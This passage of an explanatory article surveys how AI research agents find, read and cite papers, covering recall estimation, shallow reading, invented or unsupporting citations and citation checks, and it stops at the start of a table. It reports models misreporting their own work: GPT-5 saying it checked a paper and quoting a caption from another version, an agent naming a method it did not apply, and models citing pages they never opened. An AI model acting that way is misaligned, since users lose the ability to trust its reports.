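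Changing the search method usually finds more relevant papers than adding another query. Sahu and colleagues found that keyword searches of academic databases recovered about 15% of a paper's references, even with 100,000 results. Following the bibliographies of the papers these searches found raised this to above 80% within 10,000 candidates. However, only 22% were in the first 100, so an agent would still have to pick the relevant papers out of a long list. The system also had the full text of the finished paper to work from. Kim and colleagues' agents couldn't follow citations, so their results are a poor guide to agents that can.

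### Estimating what a search missed

Reviewers can roughly estimate a query's recall by checking how many of a small set of known relevant papers it finds. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) tested its query on 15 such papers. The query found 14 of them (93%), above the review's threshold of 80%. A broader query found all 15 but returned about 348,000 results, 69 times as many, so the reviewers kept the narrower one.

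With so few papers, the true recall could be anywhere from about 68% to almost 100%, and the papers people already know tend to be the easy ones to find. If a known paper is missing from an agent's report, the user can find where it was lost by checking the database for its title, then the raw search results, then the agent's list of rejected papers.

The overlap between two searches gives another estimate. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's papers, which suggests that it finds about half of all relevant papers. Since it found 30, there should be about 60 in total:

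estimated total = (papers in search 1 × papers in search 2) / papers in both

Together the searches found 50 different papers, or about 83% of the total estimated by capture–recapture. Biologists developed this method to count fish and birds.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived a more careful version with a margin of error. For these numbers, it gives about 12 missed papers, with a standard deviation of about 6. One standard deviation either way puts completeness between 74% and 90%. The formula assumes that every listed paper is relevant, so someone has to screen both lists first. Otherwise, irrelevant papers that appear on only one list make the search look less complete than it is.

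The formula also assumes that every relevant paper is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Two searches of the same index break both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, but 40 are missing from the index or use unfamiliar terms, so neither search can find them. The searches find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. The formula again gives a total of 60 and a completeness of 83%, but the true completeness is 50%.

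Even if every relevant paper can be reached, two searches that favour the same well-known papers will overlap too much, and the user will think the search is more complete than it is. Two queries by the same agent through the same retriever are about the worst case. Pairing a keyword search in one database with a citation search from a colleague's reading list would be much better. If two searches deliberately cover different fields, they will overlap too little, and the user will think the search is less complete than it is.

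The method can also overlook papers that the search itself missed. In one of Webster and Kemp's examples, two reviewers found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common, which suggests that they missed only about four. But both were reading the same 8,000 or so search results, so the estimate doesn't cover papers outside them. The same limit applies to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), in which a second reader checked 122 rejected records and restored seven. The researchers estimated that they had kept 98.6% of the eligible papers their searches returned. If those searches had found half of the eligible literature, the review would cover about 49% of it.

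With many searches, an estimate called Chao1 uses the number of papers that turned up only once and the number that turned up exactly twice:

estimated total = different papers found + (found once)² / (2 × found twice)

When repeated searches find many papers once but few twice, there are probably many left to find. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate how many useful documents some online sources held. It named capture–recapture as its method but instead scaled up a small sample. For one source, sampling found 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. The Chao1 estimator, which uses these counts, gives a total of about 1,500, while the agent had originally answered 100. It is therefore worth checking that an agent did the calculation it names.

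### When to stop searching

*Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) notes that most researchers stop searching when they feel they have enough papers, and proposes using the overlap estimate to decide instead. The user can run one more search by a different route and check how many of the relevant papers it finds are already on the list. If 27 out of 30 are, the list's recall is about 90%, though with so few papers the true figure could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Repeated searches that find nothing new are weaker evidence that the list is complete when they all use the same retriever.

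Using up a fixed budget doesn't replace such a check. *HALT* (2026) reports an experiment on 511 questions where an agent had stopped before it found all the facts it needed. The agent's accuracy rose from 16% to 32% when the researchers made it continue until it had those facts, and to 31% when they made it use its whole search budget. Unlike these questions, a literature search has no short list of facts to find, so the user has to rely on estimates of what is missing.

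### How much recall a task needs

Claims of novelty need the highest recall, because a single earlier paper can refute them. Suppose that 30% of the ideas an agent checks already appear in exactly one paper. If the agent's search has a recall of 50% and finds nothing, the chance that someone has already published the idea falls only from 30% to 18%. With a recall of 90%, it falls to 4%.

Systematic reviews and medical guidelines also need high recall, since missing a trial can change the combined result. Altammami and colleagues reviewed automated search methods. One had a recall of 80%, and another, built to return few irrelevant papers, had 40%. They found no study that had validated a complete automated pipeline in a working guideline programme.

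A few good papers are enough for someone who wants a method to try or an introduction to a topic. One solid paper is enough to show that something is possible, or that method A doesn't always beat method B. It is harder to tell whether A usually beats B. If a search found ten of the 20 relevant papers and missed the rest at random, those ten would probably give the right answer. But a search is more likely to miss papers that use older terms or come from another field, and those papers may report different results.

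## Reading the papers that were found

Finding a paper helps only if the agent reads enough of it. Many agents judge a paper by its title, snippet or abstract, stop at the first passage that seems to answer the question, or mistake another site's paraphrase for the paper's own words. Snippets and abstracts can leave out details that change the answer. For example, researchers may state in the abstract that method A beats method B, but disclose only in an appendix that they tuned A and left B at its default settings.

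Current agents often cite pages they have never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports from each of two models with web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two thirds of each model's reports, the model had opened none of the pages it cited. Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Yu and colleagues had found that older models did the same.

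### Simple requests through a chat window

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested whether chat assistants could do the basic operations of literature work. They typed requests by hand into the web interfaces of ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and GPT-5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people checked every answer. The 840 test cases covered four tasks:

| Task | Cases | Requirement for success | Failure rate |
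|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 300 | Correct bibliographic entries for 3, 5 or 10 named papers | 2–9% for three papers, 48–98% for ten |
| Content extraction | 140 | Five correct details from one paper | 73–91% |
| Paper discovery | 100 | Exactly the right papers on a topic from a given month | 68–80% |
| Claim verification | 300 | Correct verdicts on 3, 5 or 10 claims, each with a link to a paper | 12–18% for three claims, 54–72% for ten |

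The papers used for citation retrieval and content extraction were free to read, so paywalls can't explain the failures there. But a case counted as a failure if even one detail was wrong. In content extraction, the model had to give the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures, the number of tables, and the captions of one figure and one table. The best system succeeded in 27% of cases. If errors in the five details were independent and equally likely, it would have got each detail right about 77% of the time.

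The models had the most trouble with the last sentence of a paper's introduction. They usually returned text from the abstract instead, which search engines often show in their snippets. They were better at counting figures and tables. Some of the wrong captions they gave weren't in the paper and came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased a table's caption.

In one case, GPT-5 was asked to count the tables in the conference version of the machine-learning paper "Attention Is All You Need". It replied that it had checked that version and found four tables, and it quoted the caption of the fourth. The conference version has only three tables, and the quoted caption apparently comes from a longer version of the paper.

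In paper discovery, the three systems judged relevance from snippets. They found 33% to 38% of the relevant papers, and only 14% to 28% of the papers they returned were correct. When GPT-4o was asked for work that uses reinforcement learning to improve video generators, it returned a paper with a similar title that did something else. The researchers then told it to search the content and verify, and it withdrew the paper and found a correct one. This suggests that GPT-4o could judge relevance but hadn't looked closely enough, although the request to verify also gave it a hint that something was wrong.

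### The same models with the full text

The clearest evidence comes from claim verification, where the model already had a link to each paper. Wu and colleagues repeated the three-claim test through the models' programming interfaces, with the complete text of the papers in the prompt:

| Model | Failures through the web interface | Failures with the full text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 3% |
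| GPT-5 | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 3% |

The models could therefore check simple claims well when given the right text. Through the web interface, they tended to read the abstract first and continue only if it didn't seem to settle the question. The failures there also include cases in which the model refused to answer or couldn't find the paper. Supplying the text also removed the unrelated pages that the web search usually brought in, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more text from the benefit of removing those pages.

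Wu and colleagues also built their own agents for content extraction and allowed each up to ten tool calls per request. Some agents used OpenAI's built-in web search, while others had separate tools for searching and for fetching a whole page. The agents built on GPT-5 got everything right in 88% to 92% of cases, and those built on GPT-4o did so in 39% to 51%.

The separate tools added 13 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 5 for GPT-5, so a fetch tool alone doesn't explain why GPT-5 did so much better than any system did through a chat window. The ability to keep working probably mattered more, since these agents took three to five times as long to respond. Commercial chat services have good reason to answer faster, and the researchers attribute much of the shallow reading to this preference for speed.

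### Ten papers at once

The failure rates rose steeply with the number of papers in a request. The multiplication rule predicts some increase, because every item has to be right. If a request for three papers succeeds with probability s, a request for ten should succeed with probability s^(10/3). For Gemini's citation retrieval, s is 0.97, so about 10% of the ten-paper requests should have failed, but 48% did. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

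| Task and model | Failures with 3 items | 5 items, predicted | 5 items, observed | 10 items, predicted | 10 items, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, GPT-4o | 2% | 3% | 18% | 7% | 98% |
| Citations, GPT-5 | 9% | 15% | 26% | 27% | 78% |
| Citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 5% | 13% | 10% | 48% |
| Claims, GPT-4o | 18% | 28% | 23% | 48% | 63% |
| Claims, GPT-5 | 12% | 19% | 45% | 35% | 72% |
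| Claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 22% | 21% | 40% | 54% |

The gaps for ten items in citation retrieval are too large to be due to chance. With about 100 requests of each size, Gemini's true failure rate on requests for three papers could be as high as 8%, but the rule would then predict a rate of only 24% for ten. Results for claim verification were closer to the rule's predictions, though GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly better than predicted with five claims and clearly worse with ten.

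Some of the excess may come from GPT-5 abandoning requests. It refused to answer or returned too few entries in 66% of cases, although it could find the same papers one at a time. If that figure refers to the ten-paper requests, about 34 in 100 produced a complete list, and 12 of those 34 contained an error, a failure rate of 35%, which is not far above the predicted 27%. GPT-5's main problem would then be abandoning whole requests, which the rule doesn't cover. Gemini always returned ten entries, but in 35% of its responses at least one identifier led to a different paper.

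Extra search results probably also make each paper harder to handle. Even when the user supplied a few links, the web search often retrieved several times as many pages. With ten papers, the model has to match titles, authors and dates across many pages, some of which contradict each other. The service may also limit how much work the model does for one reply, which would leave less for each paper.

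A newer experiment suggests that the number of items matters more than the amount of text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models lists of 2 to 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Every model had judged each item correctly on its own. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the text. Padding the items with irrelevant sentences more than doubled the length of the text but hardly changed the results.

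With 1,000 items, no model got more than 40% of the totals right. That alone doesn't prove that each item became harder to judge, because a model that judges 99.9% of items correctly would get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time. The padding was also repetitive and easy to ignore, unlike pages from ten papers on the same subject. Still, a harness that splits up reading should probably limit the number of papers in each batch as well as the length of the text.

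The simplest remedy is to send one paper per request. Gemini's result with three papers implies that it gets about 99% of single citations right. At that rate, ten separate requests would all succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 52% for one request that covers all ten.

### Getting hold of the full text

An agent can't read the body of a paper it can't access. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites estimates, some from 2018, that more than 80% of research is free to read in astronomy and tropical medicine, about half in biomedical research, and less than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. It also cites a 2025 study by Lau and Golder, in which AI tools limited to free papers found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for traditional searches.

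Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues measured the effect of access more directly in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They used a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Two coding agents searched for these articles with the same prompt, once without a library login and once with one. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, found 15 without it and 79 with it.

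Access affected which papers the agents found because many articles mention the phrase only in the body. A search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which indexes titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text. Searches on this topic therefore depend on full text more than most. Each agent ran only once under each condition, but gains of 40 and 64 articles are too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs.

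Agents also had trouble with papers for reasons other than subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login that agent found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex wasn't blocked and found eight. The magazine *Weather* offers many of its older articles only as scanned images, which can't be searched for text. An agent should therefore list in its report the papers it couldn't open and why, so that the user can supply the files.

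### How well current agents read

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave three tools all 102 articles as PDFs, with no web access. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script checked the quotations against the files.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word quotations | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
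| Of these, on the stated page | 100 | 98 | 42 |
| Substantial articles recognized | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions mistaken for substantial ones | 66 of 84 | 34 of 84 | 65 of 84 |

Codex's quotations were perfect, much better than the content extraction in *PaperAsk*, though here the tools didn't have to find the files first. Codex was much worse at judging what the articles were about. It classed 84 articles as discussing the Spanish plume in substance, but the experts put only 18 in that group. A review built on its database would greatly exaggerate how much researchers have studied the subject.

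The tools also had trouble identifying articles that described a finer detail, a trough of low pressure ahead of a weather front. The experts had marked seven such articles. NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, found six of them but wrongly added 33 others, while Codex found one and added none. The experts' labels involve some judgment, and the tools might have done better if they had received the 102 articles one at a time instead of all at once.

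Other tests from 2026 also show that locating a passage is easier than understanding a whole paper. In *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of detailed questions about research papers, GPT-5 scored highest, with 68.2% for correctness and completeness. *Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks that require reading a whole paper without knowing in advance where to look. One such task might be to notice that the number of patients in the methods doesn't match the number in a table. These tasks give a search no target, and Li and colleagues found that retrieving selected passages brought no significant improvement across 15 models.

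Selective reading works better when the question is specific. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) tested agents on 47 questions that required evidence from several papers, such as what the best score on a benchmark was in the past month. Agents that could request single sections gave better answers, used less text and finished sooner than agents that searched Google and read whole pages. But they also had a search tool with better filters, so section-by-section reading may explain only part of the improvement. *IntrAgent* (2026) also chooses sections first, but it handles only text, so it misses results that appear only in a figure or table.

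In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote biology questions that could be answered only from a particular figure or table. They gave models each question with an image of the figure or table, with the whole paper as a PDF, or with nothing else. The leading models did very well with the image, worse with the whole paper, and worse again when they had to find the paper themselves. So they can often read a table but may fail to find the right one in a long paper. Web search and code tools helped a lot with questions about the main text of papers, but less with questions about supplementary files, which come in many formats and often contain the detailed data.

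### When more reading helps

To test whether fuller reading improves a report, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 questions again. This time the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited. In some versions, the prompt also told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. A language model then judged how many of each report's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents justified:

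| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone did little for Luna, but together they cut the share of overstated conclusions by more than half for both models. An instruction to mention limitations is of little use to an agent that hasn't seen the pages where they appear. The exact percentages depend on the judge, and a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge flagged. Even an agent that has the text may not use it. The main failure of the deep research systems in *Mr.LHDR* (2026) was trusting memory over retrieved evidence.

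Abstracts may be enough for choosing which papers to consider. Kim and colleagues let their GPT-4.1 agent read beyond the abstract while searching for papers that could advance a project. They tried six arrangements, from adding the introduction to opening the full paper, and none raised recall by much. The test may understate the value of reading, because the tool cut off each paper after 12,000 characters, about 41% of the typical body. Reading also used up some of the agent's five search rounds. An agent with a small budget could reasonably screen papers by their abstracts and read in full only those it intends to cite.

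### Checking whether an agent read a paper

An agent's claim that it read something is poor evidence that it did, as GPT-5's miscounted tables show. But Wu and colleagues found that a model's explanations can help predict whether its answers are correct. They asked models to explain their answers, labelled each explanation by whether the answer was correct, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to tell the two groups apart. It classified 96% of held-out examples correctly.

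For Gemini, someone who knew only the task and the number of items could have guessed correctly about 78% of the time, so the classifier did learn something beyond those two facts. But it learned from two models' explanations on these four tasks, and some failures, such as open refusals, are easy to spot. It would need retesting before being used for a different agent.

The log of fetched pages is more direct evidence. If it contains no fetch of a paper, any details the agent gives from the paper's body came from memory or from another site. The papers in Kim and colleagues' test were typically about 29,000 characters long, so a logged fetch that returned only 2,000 probably got an abstract or a login page.

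An agent may download a complete document without reading all of it. *CORE* (2026) describes an agent whose "visit" tool passes the document to a separate model, which returns only what it selects as relevant. Extracts can work well. When Singha Roy and colleagues had models revise their reports, extracts from the cited documents improved the scores at least as much as the full documents did, but the researchers had deliberately collected evidence both for and against each claim. An operator whose agent relies on extracts should have the extracting model look for both kinds of evidence, and should keep the original text so that someone can check for omissions.

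Quotations with page numbers are easy to check automatically. Al Kalbani and colleagues' script searched for each quotation on the stated page and then in the rest of the document, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation. A quotation from the results or methods is better evidence that the agent read the paper than one from the abstract, which it could have copied from a snippet. The script doesn't test whether the agent understood the passage, so a person still has to read some quotations in context.

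The user can also ask about something that appears only in the body of the paper, such as the number of participants who dropped out. A correct answer may still come from memory. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) used 91 biology questions that experts had designed to be unanswerable from an abstract, and GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% of them correctly without looking anything up. If that rate applied independently to each question, a model working from memory would get three in a row right about 0.5% of the time. But a model that remembers one detail of a famous paper probably remembers others, so the check works best on recent or obscure papers. Asking about something the paper doesn't contain also helps, because an agent that has read the whole text should report that it isn't there.

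## Citing sources that exist and support the claim

A cited source must exist, its details (such as the title, authors and identifier) must be right, and it must support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it cited belongs to an eye study that never mentions vaccines. A program that only checked whether the number existed would have accepted the citation.

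### Dead links and invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web pages exist. They collected the links that ten models, mostly from 2025, gave in answer to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. When a link didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and as hallucinated if it had none. The abstract mentions 53,090 links, but the ten models' totals add up to 23,269.

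| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 models with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |

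Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models that only searched. But Gemini's agent accounts for the whole difference, since OpenAI's had a lower rate than the average search model. Gemini's reports had 113 links on average, and about 15 of those led to pages that apparently never existed. OpenAI's reports had 41 links on average, including one or two of that kind.

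Stale and hallucinated links need different fixes. A stale link suggests that the agent found a real page through an outdated index, and an archived copy may still contain the evidence. The model probably made up a hallucinated link itself, which a harness can prevent by accepting only addresses that the agent's tools returned. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but their hallucination rate could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as hallucinated.

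In a second experiment, three newer models gave 168,021 links in their answers to 2,177 expert questions, and 8.2% of the links were dead. The rate ranged by field from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on healthcare.

Rao and colleagues then gave these three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests a link and checks the archive if the link fails. The models could use it to correct their answers before submitting them. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

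The final dead-link rates are probably underestimates. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or didn't respond in time. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. The paper's breakdown of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed also lists 1.8% as likely hallucinated, three times the dead-link rate it reports for that model. GPT-5.1 cited only 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main experiment, so some of its improvement may come from citing fewer links. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

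Invented sources have become much less common since models gained web search. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's didn't exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 was dead. Checking that a source exists is even easier in a closed collection. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant that answers from a research group's own papers. After each answer, a separate audit adds a warning if it can't verify a reference. In a test with 300 invented references, the assistant produced no fabricated citation to its own collection.

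### Getting the details right

A model can find the right paper and still get its bibliographic details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for full bibliographic entries for 931 real papers. The models had web search and each paper's title and authors. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field.

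Entries had about eight applicable fields on average, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of entries would be fully correct. The errors must therefore cluster. When a model got the author or year wrong, it usually got the journal and DOI wrong too, which suggests it had used the record of a different paper. Most of the other errors were less serious. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% contained invented information.

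The models' citation entries were 92.7% accurate for famous papers and 65.0% accurate for papers from 2025 and 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. This suggests that the models rely on memory even when they can search.

Fetching the record from a database by its identifier and having the model correct its entry to match raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the answer key came largely from the same service that supplied the records. Keeping searching and correcting separate also helped, since the models introduced new errors more often when they did both at once (4.8% compared with 0.8%).

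### Real papers that don't support the claim

Jeong gave three open models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them research questions that nobody has yet answered. Of the 4,863 citations the models produced, only about 35 (0.7%) had an invented identifier. The language model GLM-5.1 then judged whether 4,649 of the real sources supported the claims, and Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the check.

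| Model | Identifier exists | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it | Doesn't support it, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Checking only that sources exist would have caught about 35 bad citations and missed the 15.9%, which is about 740 citations. The figures for GLM-5.1 are rough because it supplied only 97 of the judged citations.

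The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have rejected a paper that supports the claim in a results table. When Jeong had 149 citations judged again with the full text, the rate was 16.1%. This suggests that using abstracts didn't inflate the result much, although the sample was small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. The choice of judge made more difference. People without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged fewer citations than the models did. The rate also depends on whether partial support counts, since the first judge found full support for only 37% of the citations.

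Onweller and colleagues found a similar pattern on the open web in a test of 14 models on 130 questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, 94% to 100% of the links worked and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the group. The researchers scored strictly, counting a fact as unsupported if the judge was unsure and applying a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including the model's own commentary.

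More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have more sources to combine. Longer research may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The scores at the two-call limit may be based on very few citations, since GPT-5.4's exact score was 78.6%, which is what 11 out of 14 would give.

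Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked medical papers against the sources they cite. They estimated that 16.9% of citations misrepresented the source, 8.0% seriously. The 8.0% is the fairer comparison with Jeong's 15.9%, which excludes citations that partly support the claim. The three models may therefore have done worse than human authors, though the difference is small using the second judge's 10.6%.

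### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published work show how many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, but the share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022. The researchers used that share as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journals), 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% in SSRN (social sciences and law). Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

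Peer review removed few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, and 85% of these references were still there.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one paper in 458, and by early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it had reached one in 277. The detection system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references wasn't fabricated. As Practical Neurology points out, the audit didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed.

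The two audits report very different rates for much the same literature. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about 20 times as high. The gap is probably due in part to Topaz and colleagues leaving out references without a PubMed identifier, since an invented reference is less likely to have one. Zhao and colleagues' excess could also include real sources that the databases don't cover.

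Neither audit can show that AI invented a particular reference. Zhao and colleagues measured an excess across millions of references, so they can't tell which references belong to it. Topaz and colleagues identified individual references but couldn't determine whether they came from AI, fraud or paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts). The evidence that AI caused much of the overall rise is stronger, because the rise followed the spread of language models and, on arXiv, the rate was higher in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

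The audits also can't be used to measure how often AI tools invent references, because authors remove some of the invented ones and add many real ones themselves. For example, if AI tools had supplied a tenth of the references on arXiv, the overall rate of 0.39% would mean that 3.9% of the AI-supplied references were invented. The audits don't distinguish research agents from ordinary chatbots either.

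Other researchers have confirmed cases by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 17 in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. They counted a reference only if repeated searches found no such publication and it contained a demonstrably false detail. This standard proves that a reference is false but not that AI produced it, although AI is the most likely explanation.

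### Expected errors and clean lists

Suppose a report has 40 citations, each with a 95% chance of being right. The expected number of errors is two (40 × 0.05). If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 13% (0.95⁴⁰).

The expected number of bad citations matters to someone who will check them anyway or who wants a reading list, and two bad leads out of 40 would waste little of that person's time. If a single bad citation can discredit the document, the chance that every citation is right matters. In 2023, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. For a 90% chance that all 40 citations are right, each would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

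The expected number of bad citations is two however the errors are distributed, but the 13% figure is correct only if errors are independent. If one report in ten had 20 bad citations and the others had none, the average would still be two, but 90% of reports would be clean. Topaz and colleagues found both scattered and concentrated errors. Only one or two references were fabricated in 91% of the affected papers, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated.

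At Jeong's rate of 15.9%, a list of 40 real sources would include about six that don't support their claims. If those errors were independent, about one such list in a thousand would have none.

### Checking citations in order of cost

The easiest check is to have a program look up every identifier, which takes seconds. The program has to distinguish "not found" from "no response". Jeong's first attempt counted lookups that failed because of rate limits as invented papers, which made fabrication look more than ten times as common as it was. The lookup should also lead to a publisher's or database's own record, not just a search result. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for nonexistent papers, taken from other papers' reference lists.

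The next check is to compare the title and authors in that record with those in the citation. This catches identifiers that work but lead to a different paper, a common fault in the Gemini lists that Wu and colleagues tested. It would also have caught the eye study if the model had given the vaccine trial's title along with the number. An operator should therefore have the agent save each source's title and first author when it opens the source.

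Automatic comparison also raises many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. RefChecker caught 32 of the problematic references but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. At those rates, it would flag about 21 references in a list of 40 with two bad ones, and 19 of the flags would be wrong. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms (20) but missed 15 of the problematic references. Some false alarms come from errors in the databases. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the record and found that 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the database's copy of the reference. Someone should therefore check a flagged reference before deleting it.

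Finding the passage that supports the claim takes the most work of any check. A script can confirm a quotation, as Al Kalbani and colleagues showed, but a person has to decide whether it justifies the claim as written. For instance, the claim may present a result in mice as a result in patients. Whether the passage reports the paper's own finding or repeats someone else's is also worth checking. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 5.3% of citations in medical papers were to secondhand sources of this kind.

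If no passage in the cited paper supports the claim, the claim should be revised or removed. Asking the agent to find another paper that supports it is risky, because the agent may well find one even if most of the literature disagrees.

Finding the supporting passages for 40 citations takes more than three hours at five minutes each, so it makes sense to start with the claims the report's conclusions depend on. Checking a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate but can't show that every citation is correct. If two of the 40 citations are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss both 56% of the time.

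## How an early error reaches the final report

A bad citation usually spoils one sentence, but an error that gets into an agent's notes early in a run can do more damage because the agent may plan later searches as if the error were true. Researchers call this error propagation.

### A wrong guess about a snooker match

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to find a snooker match played before 2022 and add up both players' points. The question didn't name the match. It gave the number of large breaks (scores in one visit to the table) each player made, a range of years in which the loser turned professional, and the month, December, in which the referee became an international referee. The researchers divided the run into eight parts and marked parts 1, 3, 7 and 8 as errors.

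| Part | What the agent did | Problem |
|---|---|---|
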